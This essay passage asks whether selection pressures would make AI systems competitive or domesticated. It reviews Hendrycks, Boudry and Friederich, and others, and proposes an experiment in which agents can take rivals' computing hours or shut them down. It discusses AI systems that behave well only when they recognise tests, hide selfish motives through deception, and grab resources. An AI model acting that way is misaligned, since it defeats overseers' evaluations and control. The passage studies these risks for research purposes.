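Artificial systems might also develop competitive drives because resources and survival help with almost any goal, an argument Bostrom calls instrumental convergence. Boudry says in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that this argument rests on contested assumptions, whereas natural selection is a proven way to produce selfish and aggressive creatures. Heylighen objects that an agent calculating how to maximise a single goal in the real world would face more possible outcomes than any computer could evaluate. That objection seems too weak, because an agent doesn't have to evaluate every outcome to notice that more computing time would help it finish a job.

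### When selection would tame AI and when it wouldn't

Natural selection might still shape machines in the future. Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that it will, because selection needs only three conditions: individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three when companies copy, modify and replace them.

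Hendrycks imagines one company that tells its agent never to break the law and another that tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has every option the first has, plus some profitable illegal ones, so it will generally do better and competitors will copy it. A developer who prefers honest agents may lose business to one who doesn't. Hendrycks also doubts that the usual causes of cooperation in animals would protect people. AI systems would have a reason to return favours only while people had something to offer, and favouring relatives would lead AI systems to favour each other.

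Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI systems can meet the three conditions, but note that dogs do too. Breeders have made most dogs meek by not letting the vicious ones reproduce. The outcome depends on who controls reproduction, and for now developers decide which AI systems to copy and release. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) also predicts that people will keep this control at first, because they decide which systems get computing power. Competition between companies needn't favour dangerous products. Boudry and Friederich point out that flying became much safer in a competitive market, partly because passengers cared about safety.

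They add that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe", since an army could select AI systems for killing, much as some breeders have selected dogs for fighting. Ordinary customers might also want an agent that is gentle with its owner and ruthless with everyone else. A house buyer, for example, would probably prefer such an agent for bargaining. Domestication could then reduce attacks on people without reducing competitive drive.

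Domestication can also be incomplete. Boudry (2025) notes in *The Selfish Machine* that dogs still sometimes bite because breeders have never fully removed their wolf traits. AI systems have no wild ancestors, but the human text they learned from might have a similar influence.

Selection can also produce traits that nobody chose. Pilgrim and colleagues set up markets in which 20 copies of a language model, each with different instructions, answered arithmetic questions. When an agent went bankrupt, an altered copy of a successful agent's instructions replaced it. In one market, agents paid for each token (a small piece of text) they wrote, while wrong answers carried no penalty. Within 25 rounds, the share of correct answers fell from 37% to 10%. The agents didn't know the rules and got no feedback, so they can't have been scheming. Accuracy fell because selection favored short answers,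 which were more often wrong.

In a comparison group without selection, accuracy rose from 38% to 67%. That rise wasn't statistically significant, but it makes random changes to the instructions an unlikely explanation for the fall. Nobody knows whether agents that win customers also tend to bully rivals, but if they do, a market could select for bullying in the same way.

Breeders must also be able to tell which individuals have the trait they want. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models people rewarding AI systems whose behaviour they favour. In the model, selection favours no alignment at all unless people target those rewards with a minimum accuracy. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that behaving well reduces a system's growth by 4 units, and that people add 10 units to the growth of every system they judge to be well behaved. If they judge correctly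 60% of the time, well-behaved systems gain 6 units on average and the others gain 4. That advantage of 2 units does not make up for the 4 lost, so good behaviour spreads only if people are right more than 70% of the time.

A system that behaves well only when it recognises a test would make such judgements less accurate. Boudry and Friederich object that a system must already be selfish to hide its selfishness, so deception can't explain where selfishness came from. But training could first produce a selfish motive through reward or imitation, and the system could then protect that motive through deception.

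All of this assumes that people remain in charge of reproduction. In *Evolvable AI*, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels contrast "breeder" scenarios, in which people control it, with "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection happens in open environments. One reason for their alarm, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, is that an AI system could pass on what it had learned instead of waiting for useful mutations. Boudry agrees that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous, as Müller, Steels and Szathmáry acknowledge in *Reply to Boudry* (2026), but he thinks it is further off than they do. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (2026), Rana and Singh call for measurable limits so that regulators can tell when a system is becoming able to evolve.

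Evidence about aggression in wild animals would be most relevant to systems that copy themselves without supervision, while evidence about dogs or tame foxes would be most relevant to systems that developers select. Selection would not necessarily make cleverer systems gentler in either case.

### Findings that would support or undercut transfer

Each of the four claims needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Would support transfer | Would undercut transfer |
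|---|---|---|
| More cognitive capacity, fewer fights | Capable agents attack less when losing is harmful, and the difference shrinks when designers remove the harm | Attacks stay level or rise with capability even when losing is harmful |
| More cognitive capacity, weaker competitive drive | In both animals and software, better learners take less from rivals that can't retaliate | Capable agents attack less but take just as much |
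| More sentience, fewer fights | Dulling animals' response to others' pain makes them fight more, and software that passes an accepted test of feeling attacks less than similar software that fails it | Software that passes the test attacks just as often, or more often when its feelings are stronger |
| More sentience, weaker competitive drive | The same comparisons, but with resources taken instead of attacks | Stronger feelings make agents try harder to win, as enjoying victory might do in mice |

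In the first row, it matters that the difference shrinks when losing no longer causes harm. If capable agents attacked less whether or not losing hurt them, the cause might be training in politeness rather than something they share with guppies. Their restraint would still be welcome, but it wouldn't show that the animal mechanism works in software.

The last two rows depend on an accepted test of feeling. Without one, a developer could not tell which programs the animal evidence applies to, even if it proved that sensitive animals are gentle.

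### A test of the first two claims

Researchers could test the claims about cognitive capacity now. They would train four models of increasing size on the same text, give them the same later training, and use unrelated problems to confirm that the larger ones are more capable. Larger models may learn politeness more thoroughly from the later training, so researchers should test each model before and after it.

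Two agents then work for different users, each with 50 hours of computing time. Extra hours let an agent finish its job slightly sooner. Each agent can take hours from the other or shut it down. Either action takes a single command, so that a weak model can do it as easily as a strong one. Researchers count shutdowns as attacks and use the number of hours taken to measure competitive drive.

Some pairs meet once, and others meet repeatedly and remember what happened. In half of the pairs both agents can use the commands, and in the other half only one can. The two most different settings would help to separate better calculation from a weaker drive:

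| Setting | If capability only improves calculation | If capability also weakens competitive drive |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated meetings, equal power | Fewer attacks and fewer hours taken, because the rival can retaliate | Fewer attacks and fewer hours taken |
| One meeting, unequal power | No fewer attacks, and as many hours taken or more | Fewer attacks and fewer hours taken |

A test that used only the first setting couldn't tell the two explanations apart.

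*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns that findings about language models often hold only for the exact prompt that produced them. Researchers should therefore word the scenario in many ways, including some that give the agents a goal and some that don't.

They would also need far more runs than most such experiments have had. Suppose that the smaller of two models attacks in 20% of runs and the larger in 15%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, and at most a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none, counting differences in either direction. The standard formula for the number of runs per group is:

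n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.85) / (0.20 − 0.15)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The result is 7.84 × 0.2875 / 0.0025, or about 900 runs for each model. The researchers would expect about 180 attacks from the smaller model and 135 from the larger. With 100 runs each, they would detect the difference about 15% of the time. Four models in four settings would need about 14,400 runs, and testing each model before and after its politeness training would double that.

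Those runs have to be independent. Pilgrim and colleagues counted each market as one observation because agents in the same market came to resemble each other. If researchers put ten agents in each run, and the correlation between their behaviour was 0.3, 900 agents would count as only 900/(1 + 9 × 0.3), or about 243, independent ones. The models raise a similar problem. If the developer trains only one model of each size, even a million runs could show only that those particular models differ. To learn about capability in general, the developer would have to train several models of each size.

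Researchers would also have to check whether the agents recognised the tests, by reading their reasoning and asking them afterwards. In the earlier example, two equally aggressive models had attack rates of 36% and 8% because one recognised 10% of tests and the other 80%. Counting only the runs without recognition gives both models a rate of 40% (36/90 and 8/20). But getting 900 such runs from the second model would take 4,500 runs in total, and the correction fails if models recognise tests without revealing it.

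Researchers could also tell a random half of the agents that the situation is a test. If those agents attack much less often than the others, a low attack rate from a model that is good at recognising tests is weak evidence that it would behave well in real use.
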